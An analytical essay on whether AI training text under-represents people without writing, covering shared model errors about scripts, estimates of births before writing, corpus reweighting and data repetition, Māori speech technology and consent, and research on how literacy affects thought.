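Training text describes many peoples through the writing of outsiders. A model can be trained on Wiessner's article about the Ju/'hoansi, and summaries of it, without a line that any of them wrote. The outsider decides what to ask and what to leave out. But text by insiders has gaps too, because people seldom explain what everyone around them already knows. A hunter writing to his cousin would have no reason to mention who receives which cut of meat, but an anthropologist may record it. Outsiders' descriptions can therefore contain more about ordinary customs than a people's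 own writing, though they contain less about how those customs feel to the people who follow them.

Text in a people's own language may have been composed by others. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, searched for running text in 300 writing systems and found enough to compare in only 45. Much of it was translations of the Bible and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Wikipedia had no usable paragraphs in 12 of the 45. Adding a Bible translation in one of these scripts to a corpus can add a new language, but the ideas in the text come from ancient Judean writers rather than from the language's speakers.

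*Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) notes, citing earlier research, that a substantial part of the web's multilingual text is machine-translated. In some of the languages that Khanna and Li call Digital Echoes, the writers may be clergy, scholars or learners, while fewer and fewer people speak the language every day.

A language's speakers can also far outnumber the people who write it. Two Guinean teenagers invented the Adlam script in the 1980s for Fulani, a West African language. Fukui says at one point that 40 million people use Adlam, but elsewhere gives the same number for Fulani speakers, many of whom don't read the script.

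### Four models and 300 scripts

If models learn about some peoples mainly from outsiders, we would expect them to repeat the outsiders' mistakes. Fukui tested this with ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, taken from a database Fukui had compiled earlier. The questions included whether people write the script from right to left, whether it began as pictures and whether people use it for religion. Fukui put all 3,000 questions to four models from competing companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.

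Judged against the database, the models answered between 74.5 and 81.5 per cent of the questions correctly. All four were wrong on 172 questions. Multiplying their error rates gives an expected total of about five, assuming that their errors were unrelated and every question was equally hard. In 137 of the 172, the models credited a script with a feature that it lacks according to the database, and in 75 of those the feature was religious use.

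Fukui argues that models describe unfamiliar non-Western scripts as religious because the written record has many descriptions of the sacred uses of well-known scripts such as Hebrew, Arabic and Ge'ez, but few of the everyday uses of lesser-known ones. All four models called the Manchu script religious, for instance, although officials of China's Qing dynasty used it for government.

The religion question is a weak basis for this conclusion. The database marks a script "no" if its use was not primarily religious, but people copied Buddhist scriptures in Manchu and Mongolian, so "yes" is a reasonable answer. Fukui acknowledges this and repeats the analysis without it. That leaves 97 shared errors, of which 62 add a feature and 35 miss one.

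Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key, which Fukui built with help from a language model. According to the key, neither Arabic nor Japanese hiragana uses diacritics, the small marks that change how a letter is pronounced. But Arabic can mark short vowels this way, and hiragana uses two small strokes to turn *ka* into *ga*. The key also marks Egyptian demotic as not running from right to left, although Egyptologists normally say it does. The models appear to be right on these questions. Mistakes in the key will tend to be concentrated among the 172 questions on which all four models disagree with it, so these need an independent check by specialists, as Fukui also recommends.

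Fukui's other main result is that the models lean the same way on the same kinds of question, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 across the ten features. Part of that agreement comes from the method. For model *m* and feature *f*, Fukui took the observed error rate *e*(*m*, *f*) and subtracted the rate *b*(*f*) that guessing would produce:

*d*(*m*, *f*) = *e*(*m*, *f*) − *b*(*f*).

The guessing rate depends only on the answer key, so it is the same for all four models. Suppose it is 80 per cent for one feature and 20 per cent for another. Model A's error rates on the two are 10 and 5 per cent, and model B's are 5 and 10. The models have their higher error rates on different features, but subtracting the guessing rate gives scores of −70 and −15 for A and −75 and −10 for B, which rank the features in the same order. Fukui reports that the raw error rates agreed less closely. The shared wrong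 answers are better evidence of a common distortion, even if the true number is well below 172.

Fukui attributes the models' common distortion to the textual record itself, because four organisations assembled their corpora independently and their models still made the same errors. But Fukui also says that all four models draw on the same web, so their agreement shows only that they have something in common. That could be everything people have ever written about these scripts, the part of it that crawlers can reach, similar filtering, or text that one model wrote and another learned from.

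The web explanation fits Manchu better. Archives in Beijing hold huge numbers of Qing government documents in Manchu, so there is plenty of written evidence of secular use, but little of it is probably on crawlable pages in a form a model could learn from. The broader explanation is more plausible for Dongba, the pictographic script of the Naxi people in south-west China, because scholars and travellers wrote much of what exists about it in other languages.

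Training a model only on scholarly books about writing systems and asking it the same questions could separate the two explanations. If it made the same errors, the source would be the written record as a whole rather than just the web. Looking up the 172 items in standard reference works would be an easier check. Fukui did neither, so the results support the claim that the models share a source of error but don't show that this source is the whole written record.

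Developers can scan, translate and add documents that exist offline, as they might for Manchu, but they cannot do that for a people whose own account nobody wrote down.

### Phones and voice messages

This imbalance may be temporary, because people no longer need to write well to leave a record. They can send voice messages, post videos and dictate. People in oral societies may now leave more of a record in a year than their grandparents did in a lifetime. Worldwide, 84 per cent of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, compared with 57 per cent in low-income countries, and 97 per cent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network.

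The count of unwritten languages could also include some that people type every day, because Ethnologue does not list scripts that people use mainly for texting or social media.

However, most of this material never reaches a training corpus. If someone in a Ju/'hoan settlement sends a cousin a voice message about a quarrel over meat, that message is a first-hand account in the language of the quarrel, but it may last only as long as the cousin's phone. On WhatsApp, encryption lets only the two of them hear it. Khanna and Li did not measure private messages, and they accept that their figures may understate how much people use these languages digitally. They add that this makes little difference for their purpose, since private messages do not contribute to training.

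If the speaker posts about the quarrel publicly on a social network, an outside crawler will often miss the post, because many large networks require a login or block crawlers. The network's owner has better access. Meta has said that it trains its models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, so the objection is stronger for a few companies.

A public video is easier for outsiders to obtain, but developers have to transcribe the speech before a text model can use it. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. Transcription works best for languages that already have a lot of recorded and written material, and the transcript must still pass the language filters.

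The new speakers are also unrepresentative of their societies. In low-income countries, more than two-fifths of people aged 10 and over do not own a phone, and mobile broadband subscribers use an average of 3.4 GB a month, compared with 20 GB in high-income countries. Worldwide, internet users are disproportionately young and urban, so an elder who knows how a camp used to settle disputes is less likely to post about it than a grandson who has moved to town. Every recording of this kind dates from the age of the phone, so adding more would reduce the literacy skew among living people but also increase the amount of present-day material in the corpus.

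## Which population a corpus should be compared with, and whether the gap can be corrected

A corpus is skewed only relative to a reference population, meaning the people, lives or societies that someone wants it to represent. The argument from missing lives doesn't specify one. If 0.1 per cent of a corpus dates from before 1900, that share is far too small to represent everyone who has ever lived, but slightly too large to represent people alive today, none of whom was born before 1900.

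### Four ways of counting people

The simplest reference population is everyone alive now, about 8.3 billion people, each counted once. Recent text comes from roughly the right period for this comparison, and the main problem is that it over-represents literate people.

Counting everyone who has ever lived gives each birth equal weight, so a baby who died in its first week in 4000 BC counts as much as a woman who died at eighty in 1990. Counting the years people lived instead gives each person a weight proportional to their lifespan. This fits text better in one respect, because eighty years of life contain much more behaviour to write about than a week does.

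Counting every society equally, whatever its size, gives the Ju/'hoansi as much weight as the Japanese. This suits questions about how many ways people have found to share food or settle quarrels, since a custom adds the same variety whether a thousand people follow it or a hundred million. Nobody has a complete list of societies, but languages can stand in for them. Khanna and Li say that most training text comes from fewer than twenty of the 7,613 languages they scored, or about a quarter of 1 per cent. Languages are only a rough substitute for societies, because many societies share English, and Khanna and Li themselves object to treating languages as fixed units with clear boundaries. A list of living languages also omits the tens of thousands that have disappeared.

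The choice of comparison population can greatly change a group's share. Palaeolithic hunter-gatherers account for 95 per cent of human history by time but only about 5 per cent of births, according to Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), and they make up none of today's population. Which count AI ethics should use depends on the claim someone wants to make, but the gap can be estimated roughly for births and for years lived.

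### How many people lived before writing

The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives the most widely quoted estimate of the number of people ever born, 117 billion up to 2022. The Bureau chose population sizes for a series of dates, assumed steady growth between them, and applied an assumed birth rate to each period. That rate was 80 births a year per 1,000 people until AD 1 and 60 from then until 1750, with lower rates since.

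The Bureau's table has no row for 3000 BC, by which time writing had begun, but its assumptions are enough to fill one in. The population grew from 5 million in 8000 BC to 300 million in AD 1, which is a yearly growth rate of

ln(300 / 5) / 8,000 ≈ 0.000512.

At that rate it reached about 65 million by 3000 BC. Dividing the increase by the growth rate gives the number of years that people lived during the period, and multiplying by the birth rate gives births:

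0.08 × (65 million − 5 million) / 0.000512 ≈ 9.3 billion.

The Bureau lists another 9.0 billion births before 8000 BC, so about 18.3 billion people, or 16 per cent of everyone ever born, were born before writing existed. The same method puts about 99 billion births, or 85 per cent, before 1800.

These shares are smaller when measured in years lived instead of births, because many people died young. Dividing births by the birth rate, which is the number of births per person per year, gives years lived. The 18.3 billion people born before writing lived about 229 billion years, an average of 12.5 years each. The Bureau's population figures imply just over 2 trillion years of human life in total, so the period before writing accounts for 11 per cent of years lived and the period before 1800 for 71 per cent.

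In January 2026, Random Lives, a website that generates the lives of randomly chosen people from history, re-estimated the number of people ever born at 66 billion, with a range of about 54 to 83 billion. Most of the difference from the Bureau's estimate comes from the Bureau's birth rates, which imply that people lived only 10 to 12 years on average through most of history. The site could find no documented population with a life expectancy that low over a sustained period. Census papyri from Roman Egypt suggest 20 to 25 years, and studies of recent foragers suggest 21 to 37. When people live longer, fewer births are needed to maintain the same population.

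| Estimate | Births before 3000 BC | Births before 1800 | Years lived before 3000 BC | Years lived before 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population Reference Bureau | 16% | 85% | 11% | 71% |
| Random Lives | 11% | 72% | 11% | 65% |

The Bureau's figures imply that the median person was born in about AD 190, while Random Lives gives 1121. The two sources agree much better on years lived, which depend on population sizes and not on birth rates. In a similar calculation, Eukaryote Writes Blog's *the funnel of human experience* (2018) estimated that people had lived 1.65 trillion years since 50,000 BC, half of them after 1309. It attributed 15 per cent of those years to people alive when it was written, about twice their share of births on the Bureau's figures.

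All the prehistoric numbers are very uncertain. The Population Reference Bureau notes that no demographic data exist for more than 99 per cent of human existence, and its current table is inconsistent. The table lists 1.1 billion births between 50,000 and 8000 BC, but steady growth from 2 million people to 5 million over that period would produce about 11 billion. The same 1.1 billion appears in an earlier edition, *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* (2018), which started with two people in 50,000 BC. For the period before 50,000 BC, the table lists 7.9 billion births, but steady growth would produce only about 1.6 billion. Recalculating both periods this way raises the share of births before writing from 16 to 18 per cent.

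Random Lives acknowledges that its figures are uncertain. Published estimates of the world's population in 10,000 BC range from 1 million to 20 million, and the paper found none for earlier dates. It used the language model Claude to combine evidence from genetics, archaeological sites and the number of people that different environments could feed, and says that Claude "mostly guessed". If every error in the recount ran in the same direction, births before 3000 BC could be as low as 7 per cent of the total or as high as 15 per cent. The starting date is also arbitrary, though moving it from 200,000 to 300,000 years ago would add only about a billion births.

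The evidence therefore supports an estimate that about 7 to 18 per cent of all people were born before writing existed. Illiteracy after that point accounts for a much larger gap. If no earlier century was more literate than 1820, when about one adult in ten could read, then between two-thirds and three-quarters of everyone ever born lived before 1800 and could not have written a page.

### The arithmetic of correction

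Pollsters have long dealt with unrepresentative samples. If too few young people answer a survey, the pollster gives each young respondent more weight. The same method applies to a corpus. If a group *g* supplies a share *p*(*g*) of the text and should supply a share *q*(*g*), each of its texts gets the weight

*w*(*g*) = *q*(*g*) / *p*(*g*).

Weighting has a cost, because the result then depends heavily on a few items. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, a guide to weighting software from Meta, set out a standard measure of this cost by the statistician Leslie Kish. It divides the square of the average weight by the average squared weight, which gives the fraction of the sample that remains effective. With the weights above, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is the sum of *q*²/*p* over the groups, so

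effective fraction = 1 / Σ (*q*(*g*)² / *p*(*g*)).

Take an invented corpus of 10 trillion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent, or 10 billion, are historical. Suppose a developer wants historical text to count for half. Each historical text gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.001 = 500, and each modern text gets about 0.5. The sum is

0.5² / 0.001 + 0.5² / 0.999 ≈ 250 + 0.25 = 250.25,

and its inverse is about 0.004. Only 0.4 per cent of the sample remains effective, as if the corpus had shrunk from 10 trillion tokens to 40 billion. Smaller corrections cost much less.

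| Target share of historical text | Weight on each historical text | Effective fraction of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 92% |
| 5% | 50 | 29% |
| 10% | 100 | 9% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.4% |

Kish's formula describes the precision of an average over independent answers, and it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers. A language model does more than compute an average, since it can learn grammar from a 2020 news report and use it to predict a sermon from 1780. So although the 0.4 per cent shows how much the result would depend on a small amount of text, it does not predict how well the model would perform.

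Weighting also assumes that, within each group, the people in the sample resemble the people outside it. This is doubtful for historical text. If a corpus contains the sermons of a Swedish minister in 1780 and nothing by his farm servant, giving Swedish text from 1780 a weight of 500 counts the minister 500 times and still leaves the servant out.

A bigger sample does not fix this either. Sarig and colleagues cite the *Literary Digest* magazine's poll before the 1936 American presidential election. It drew on magazine readers, telephone lists and club memberships, and received about 2.4 million replies. It predicted a clear victory for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won 62 per cent of the vote. Poorer voters were less likely to be on the lists, and people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to post their replies.

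### What repeating old text costs

Developers can apply weights by showing a model some texts more often than others. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, give the number of repetitions *r* as

*r* = *h* × *D*(total) / *D*(target),

where *D*(total) is the number of tokens in the whole training run, *D*(target) is the number of different tokens in the scarce source, and *h* is the share of training that the source should fill. In the invented case, half of 10 trillion divided by 10 billion is 500. The model would read every historical text 500 times. The alternative is to train on 10 billion historical and 10 billion modern tokens once each, which means discarding 99.8 per cent of the corpus.

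Repeating training text works well at first. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models on the same text for between one and 16 passes and compared them with models that saw only new text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about four or five passes in shorter training runs, and after about ten in the longest. With a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion.

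Those models had nothing else to read. Sedova and colleagues, working at Apple, mixed a scarce source with plentiful general text in more than 2,000 training runs. In their main experiments they limited the amount of German and mixed it with English. The model could then usefully read the scarce text up to 15 or 20 times, because new English text kept arriving alongside it. To describe the diminishing returns, they count the scarce text as though it contained

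*D*(target) × [1 + *r*₁ × (1 − e^(−(*r* − 1)/*r*₁))]

tokens, where *r*₁ is a constant estimated from the experiments. For the first few repetitions this grows almost as fast as *r* does. After many it levels off at (1 + *r*₁) times the original amount, and further reading adds almost nothing.

Chai and Xiong object that formulas of this type cannot describe actual harm. In about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check, the model ended up worse than one trained on the same text only once. *SMOL* (2025), which presents a collection of professional translations into 115 under-represented languages, reports a practical example. The collection pairs the same English sentences with translations in many languages, so a model learning to translate into English was trained on each English sentence about 115 times in a single pass. The model overfitted, memorising the examples instead of learning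 to translate, and it got worse in every language pair.

Heavy repetition of one part of a corpus can also damage the rest of what a model learns. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) filled 10 per cent of each training run with repeated documents and varied how many times each one recurred. Their largest model, with 344 million parameters, did worst somewhere between 100 and 155 repetitions, where it predicted new text only as well as a model trained with two-thirds of the computing power. Repeating a few documents thousands of times did less harm, as did repeating many documents a few times. The one-third loss is a rough figure, because Chudnovsky and colleagues converted scores into computing power with a curve fitted to six models.

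Developers tend to repeat data fewer times than the most favourable results would support. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) describes a multilingual training run that capped text in smaller languages at six passes. The useful number of passes may also be lower for larger collections than for tiny ones. In *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), a model with 1.43 billion parameters trained only on Arabic did best with 24 passes when it had 25 million tokens, and with eight when it had 2 billion.

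At 20 repetitions, the 10 billion historical tokens in the invented case would fill 2 per cent of the training run, far short of half. Real developers could reach a larger share with the 242 billion tokens of old books from Harvard, which would fill about 6 per cent of a run of 15 trillion tokens at four repetitions and 32 per cent at 20. No experiment described here used a model with more than about 2 billion parameters, so the limits for the largest models are uncertain.

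Adding new text is usually better than repeating old text, even when the new text is a worse match. Sedova and colleagues compared a small set of the highest-quality web pages with a larger set chosen less strictly. After 30 billion tokens of training, the larger set gave a lower (better) loss, 2.33 compared with 2.80. By analogy, a developer who wants a model to know more about 1850 would probably gain more from scanning parish letters than from training on the same novels a tenth time.

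### People with no text at all

The weight *q*/*p* is undefined when *p* is zero. As *p* approaches zero, the weight grows without limit and the effective fraction falls towards zero. Survey statisticians require every member of the target population to have some chance of being in the sample, a condition they call positivity. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a survey about North America that questions only people in the United States, whose answers cannot be weighted to represent Canada.

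Defining groups broadly can hide missing support. A group called "people before 1800" has a positive *p* because Cicero's letters are online. Increasing the group's weight would appear to correct the share of premodern people in general, but it would give more influence to Cicero and others who wrote. Splitting the group by whether people lived in literate societies shows that *p* is zero for those who did not.

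When data don't cover part of the target population, statisticians often drop the uncovered cases or limit extreme weights. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on judging decisions from past records, points out that these remedies typically change the target population. If a developer removes people without text from the target, the problem becomes manageable, but the answer then applies only to people who left text.

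For many people, *p* is zero only because nobody has collected or digitised what exists, such as the Manchu government documents in Beijing's archives or an anthropologist's field notebooks. Tape recordings can include people who never wrote anything. Collectors can also record living oral traditions, which may preserve stories about much earlier generations. But those stories have passed through many tellers, so a recording made in 2026 is better evidence of how people tell the story in 2026 than of how anyone spoke in 1700.

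No one can collect the words of the billions of people who died before writing existed, or of later people whose societies disappeared without leaving a record. Archaeologists can draw inferences from remains, and geneticists can also trace where groups moved and whom they had children with, but neither can recover how people in a particular camp talked about a man who kept the meat for himself.

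### Recording te reo Māori

Te reo Māori, the Māori language, had no written form until the early 1800s. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that belongs to five *iwi*, or tribes, in the far north of New Zealand, has recorded and archived broadcasts since 1990. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, listed 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio gathered since 2014, along with 600 digital video tapes, 50 VHS cassettes and hundreds of audio cassettes.

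Te Hiku wanted software that could transcribe the recordings. Its staff first explained the purpose to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud at the station, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. They then invited the public to contribute through a campaign called Kōrero Māori. More than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and read over 200,000 phrases, which came to more than 300 hours of speech.

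Contributors keep ownership of their recordings, according to The Spinoff's *reclaiming the future*. Te Hiku releases its tools under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Kukutai (2024) reports that the terms for its programming interface forbid using it for surveillance, tracking or building Māori corpora.

The training audio eventually grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours, and the share of words the software got wrong fell from 27 to 10 per cent, according to Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*. At 150 words a minute, 5,000 hours is about 45 million words, some of them in English. This is a very large collection for the language, but less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of the size of the Olmo 3 corpus. It is close in size to the smallest German collection that Sedova and colleagues tested.

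Transcription loses part of what people said. Leoni and colleagues at Te Hiku found that when the speaker changed, their software often stopped transcribing until the first speaker resumed. A transcript of an argument could therefore contain only one side.

The software also made mistakes with regional speech. Many native speakers in the far north pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo*, "to listen", sounds like "hakarongo". The spelling stays the same, so even a perfect transcript doesn't show the accent. One new version began to split such words, writing *whakamua*, "forward", as *haka mua*, which makes no sense. Te Hiku's staff suspected that adding 930 hours of English had caused the software to write *h* wherever speakers pronounced one.

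That version made fewer errors overall, and a developer who looked only at the error rate might well have released it. The language specialists would not approve it because it misrepresented the people it was for. The team fixed the problem by adding about 90 hours from Kōrero Māori, which has many regional voices, and over 500 hours of artificial recordings that switched between languages.

Other archives have recordings that could go through the same process. The University of Auckland Library is testing Te Hiku's software on its Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound, which should show how well the software handles other dialects and poorer recordings. The public broadcaster RNZ announced terms for sharing its archive recordings with Te Hiku. The terms included a check on how accurately the software transcribed names that people no longer use, and prohibited any reuse beyond what the parties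 had agreed.

*SMOL* covers many more languages, but its text consists of translations of English sentences that someone else chose. A model can learn from them how a language expresses an English sentence, but not what speakers of that language would have chosen to talk about.

OpenAI took a third approach with Whisper, its speech recognition system. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that the company trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours in te reo Māori. OpenAI got more than four times as much Māori audio as Kōrero Māori's volunteers recorded in ten days, without needing to persuade any elders. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues objected to this method in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023). They ask where such developers got Indigenous data, and who gave them the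 right to build on it and release the result (quoted in Willison, *8th February 2023*, 2023).

### Communities that do not want to be included

Some communities reject the assumption, often made in arguments for correcting a corpus, that absence harms people and inclusion helps them. Experts whom Chandran interviewed say that speech technology can help preserve a language, but that taking recordings without consent risks abuse and a distorted picture of the culture. Leoni and colleagues add that some Māori knowledge is not for everyone, and that careful curation lets Te Hiku share it only with the people who should have it. Te Hiku could not limit access in this way if the knowledge were in a public pretraining corpus.

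Consent from individuals may not be enough. In The Spinoff's article, a speaker named Shedlock argues that information about a family or tribe belongs to the group, because many people hold it at once. On this view, a grandson who uploads his grandmother's stories gives away something that also belongs to the rest of his family or tribe.

*Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) describes a synthetic voice that Keegan, a university researcher, built from recordings of Katipa, a Māori speaker. Instead of releasing the voice publicly, Keegan began discussing with Katipa's three iwi (tribes) how they could become its guardians. A company donated a year of web hosting and computing power so the voice could run in the meantime.

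Refusal also has a drawback for the communities. A general model will still answer questions about Māori life, and if it cannot learn from Māori recordings, it will rely more on what outsiders wrote. Communities are also rarely unanimous, and 2,500 people volunteered for Kōrero Māori within days. But they volunteered on Te Hiku's terms, which do not permit a company to add their voices to a general corpus. A developer who set a target share for Māori speech and treated every shortfall as an error to correct would override a deliberate decision by some of the speakers.

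## Whether literacy and way of life change how people think and act

The second premise of the argument from missing lives is that the missing people behave, or behaved, differently enough to matter. Nobody can recover the words of people who left no text, but a model might not need them if those people behaved much like the people who did leave text. For example, if a Kalahari camp, a Roman household and a shared flat in 2024 all dealt with selfish people in much the same way, a corpus that covered only the flat would teach a model most of what there is to know about how people deal with selfishness.

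The premise is hard to test because people missing from the training text differ from those represented in it in several ways at once. People who cannot read have usually not been to school, and they are also more likely to be poor, live in the countryside and grow their own food. If they answer a psychologist's question in an unusual way, any of these differences could be the reason.

### The claim that writing reshapes thought

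In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt made the best-known case that literacy changes how people think. They argue that people in a society without writing remember what still matters to them and forget the rest, so their traditions adjust to the present without anyone noticing. They call such traditions homeostatic, after the way a body keeps its condition steady.

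One of their examples comes from the Tiv of Nigeria, who argued over genealogies in court to establish what one man owed another. British administrators wrote the genealogies down for use in later judgments. Forty years later, officials were still consulting these lists, but the Tiv said they were wrong. Families had grown, split and moved, and the Tiv had changed their genealogies to match. Similarly, the Gonja of northern Ghana said around 1900 that the founder of their state had seven sons, one for each division whose chief could become ruler. Two of the divisions then disappeared, and sixty years later the Gonja said that the founder had five sons.

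Once people write a tradition down, the old version stays available and later readers can find contradictions in it. Goody and Watt suggest that this happened in Greece after scribes recorded Homer, and that it helped produce both formal logic and a firm distinction between myth and history. They call their generalisations about Greece tentative and reject any radical difference between the minds of literate and non-literate people. Many later writers dropped these qualifications. Cole and Cole (2006), in *Rethinking the Goody Myth*, show that both critics and admirers credited Goody with the view that literacy drives social change by itself, which he had denied from the start. Goody also accepted a correction from Kathleen Gough, who pointed out that literacy had spread widely in China and India without always making people more democratic or sceptical of authority.

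Walter Ong, a Jesuit scholar of literature, went further in *Writing Is a Technology That Restructures Thought* (1986), arguing that without writing, the literate mind "would not and could not think as it does", even when a person is speaking rather than writing. People in oral cultures have to keep knowledge in memory, so they store it in proverbs, rhythms and stories. He thought this left them little room for exploratory thinking and made them incapable of the long chains of analysis found in Plato.

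Although the Tiv genealogies are good evidence of what a society retains, they do little to support Ong's claim about individuals. A man who argues in court that his great-grandfather's marriage gives him rights over a field is already reasoning from premises to a conclusion. Testing Ong's claim requires giving the same problems to people who can and cannot read.

### White bears in Novaya Zemlya

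The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied this question in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in the early 1930s, while the state was collectivising farms and opening schools. In *The Making of Mind*, he describes five groups: illiterate women in remote villages, illiterate peasants who still farmed for themselves, women on short courses for kindergarten teachers, barely literate activists on collective farms, and women at a teacher-training school. His team talked with people in tea houses and around campfires, sometimes for hours, and presented the test problems as riddles.

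In one riddle, the researchers told a 37-year-old villager that all bears are white in the far north, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. They then asked him what colour the bears there are. He replied that there are different sorts of bears. When they repeated the problem, he said that he had seen a black bear and no others, and added, "We always speak only of what we see." When they pressed him again, he said that a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear could be believed, but that he had not seen one himself. A young Uzbek who was listening then gave the expected answer.

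Luria concluded that people without schooling reasoned well about matters they knew but had not learned to use syllogisms. They distrusted premises from outside their experience and did not treat them as universal, so they saw the problem as a set of unconnected statements. People with even a year or two of schooling drew the conclusion at once.

The villager may also have been able to reason from a premise but unwilling to vouch for a distant place on a stranger's word. Asked whether cotton grows in England, which he had been told was cold and damp, he answered that if it is cold there, it won't grow. This is a valid inference that doesn't commit him to the premise. His caution was sensible in a village where most knowledge came from witnesses, and perhaps prudent when the strangers came from the government's side during collectivisation. However, refusal cannot explain everything. When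 Luria asked people to repeat a syllogism about gold and rust, some turned the premises into separate questions, so they had not heard them as parts of one argument.

Later experiments suggest that much of the difference comes from how people understand the task. Michael Cole and Sylvia Scribner got similar answers to syllogisms from unschooled adults in Liberia. But in *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* (Dias, Roazzi and Harris, 2005), adults in Brazil with little or no schooling reasoned from the premises more often when the problems were set on a distant planet. Nobody can have seen the animals on an imaginary planet, so listeners have no reason to leave the question to someone who has.

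The same ambiguity affects Luria's sorting tasks. An illiterate peasant called Rakmat was shown drawings of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and refused to remove the log because tools are useless without wood. He conceded that no single word covers both wheels and pliers. He evidently saw that they were different kinds of thing, but thought this was a poor reason to separate them.

Luria also reported that uneducated people did not see many optical illusions and that susceptibility rose with education, but this result has held up less well. Arunkumar, van Paridon and colleagues (2021), in *Do illiterates have illusions?*, tested it with 161 people in Chennai, India, who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate. They showed each person illusions and control images that lacked whatever causes the illusion.

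The control images are needed because a confused participant can seem immune to an illusion. If arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, someone who sees the illusion answers "unequal" and is wrong every time. Someone who is confused by the laptop and presses buttons at random is right half the time, and so seems to see through the illusion. Researchers can use the control images to detect this guessing, because the guesser gets half of those wrong too. Weaker readers in Chennai made more mistakes overall, but Arunkumar and colleagues found no meaningful effect of literacy on susceptibility to the illusions. They also report that Russian historians now doubt Luria's account of this part of his work.

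### Readers who never went to school

Luria's educated groups had been to classes, joined collective farms and met officials, so his comparison cannot isolate the effect of reading. The Vai of Liberia allowed a better comparison. About 150 years before the study, they had invented a script for their language in which each character stands for a syllable. Between a fifth and a quarter of Vai men could read and write it, having learned it from one another without schools or professional teachers. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, could therefore compare unschooled readers of Vai both with people who had been to school and with people who had neither been to school nor learned the script.

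Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults in Liberia. The tests included sorting and reasoning tasks like those earlier psychologists had used as the basis for claims about literacy. Scores rose with years of schooling. Men who could read only the Vai script did no better than those who could not read at all.

Scribner and Cole then tested a narrower hypothesis, that learning to write makes people better at analysing language. They asked people to explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, to define words and to distinguish a thing from its name. Vai readers did slightly better on some of these tasks. But people who did well on one task were hardly more likely to do well on another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that literacy produces a single ability to analyse language.

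Finally, they looked at what the Vai used writing for and designed tests to match. The Vai mostly wrote letters, but they also kept accounts and lists of who had given what at a funeral. In one test, people learned a simple racing game and then explained it, without the board in front of them, to someone who had never seen it. The Vai readers gave far more information and usually began with what kind of game it was, just as a good Vai letter begins with its subject. In another test, people listened to sentences broken into syllables and put them back together. Advanced readers did best, as one would expect from people used to reading a script with no spaces between words. The readers had no advantage when the sentences were broken into whole words instead.

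These results weaken the general claim. The broad improvements that psychologists had attributed to literacy appeared only with schooling. Literacy itself affected only skills close to letter-writing and to working out a difficult script, and even on tests of those skills, some people who could not read did as well as those who could.

One limit of the study is that the Vai men were not assigned to learn the script at random, so men who were already good at explaining things may have been keener to learn it. Also, few Vai used writing for the long arguments with earlier texts that Goody and Watt had in mind, and Scribner and Cole expected a wider range of uses to have wider effects. Even if schooling rather than literacy explains the differences, most people who cannot write have also missed school, so a training corpus with few of their words still under-represents people who approach abstract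 questions differently.

### Brains of adults who learn to read late

Learning to read changes the brain, even in adulthood. Literate adults have a region of visual cortex specialised for strings of letters, called the visual word form area (Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene, *The emergence of the visual word form*, 2018). For *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten could not read and 22 had learned only as adults. The better people read, the more strongly this region responded to writing, and the late learners showed the effect too.

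Adults who learn to read may already differ from those who don't, so studies that follow the same people through training are more convincing. *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates* reports that six months of lessons strengthened connections between the visual cortex and deeper parts of the brain, with larger changes in people whose reading improved more. Boltzmann and Rüsseler (2013), in *Training-related changes in early visual processing of functionally illiterate adults*, trained 20 adults who read poorly and compared them with 10 untrained poor readers and 14 ordinary readers. An early electrical brain response to written words grew only in the trained group.

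Differences in the brain's structure are harder to interpret. *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* cites a scanning study that found more grey matter in several regions in people who learned to read late than in illiterate adults. The paper also reports its own count of neurons in part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. It found no difference between men with at most four years of schooling and men with at least eight. The extra grey matter may reflect more connections between cells rather than more cells.

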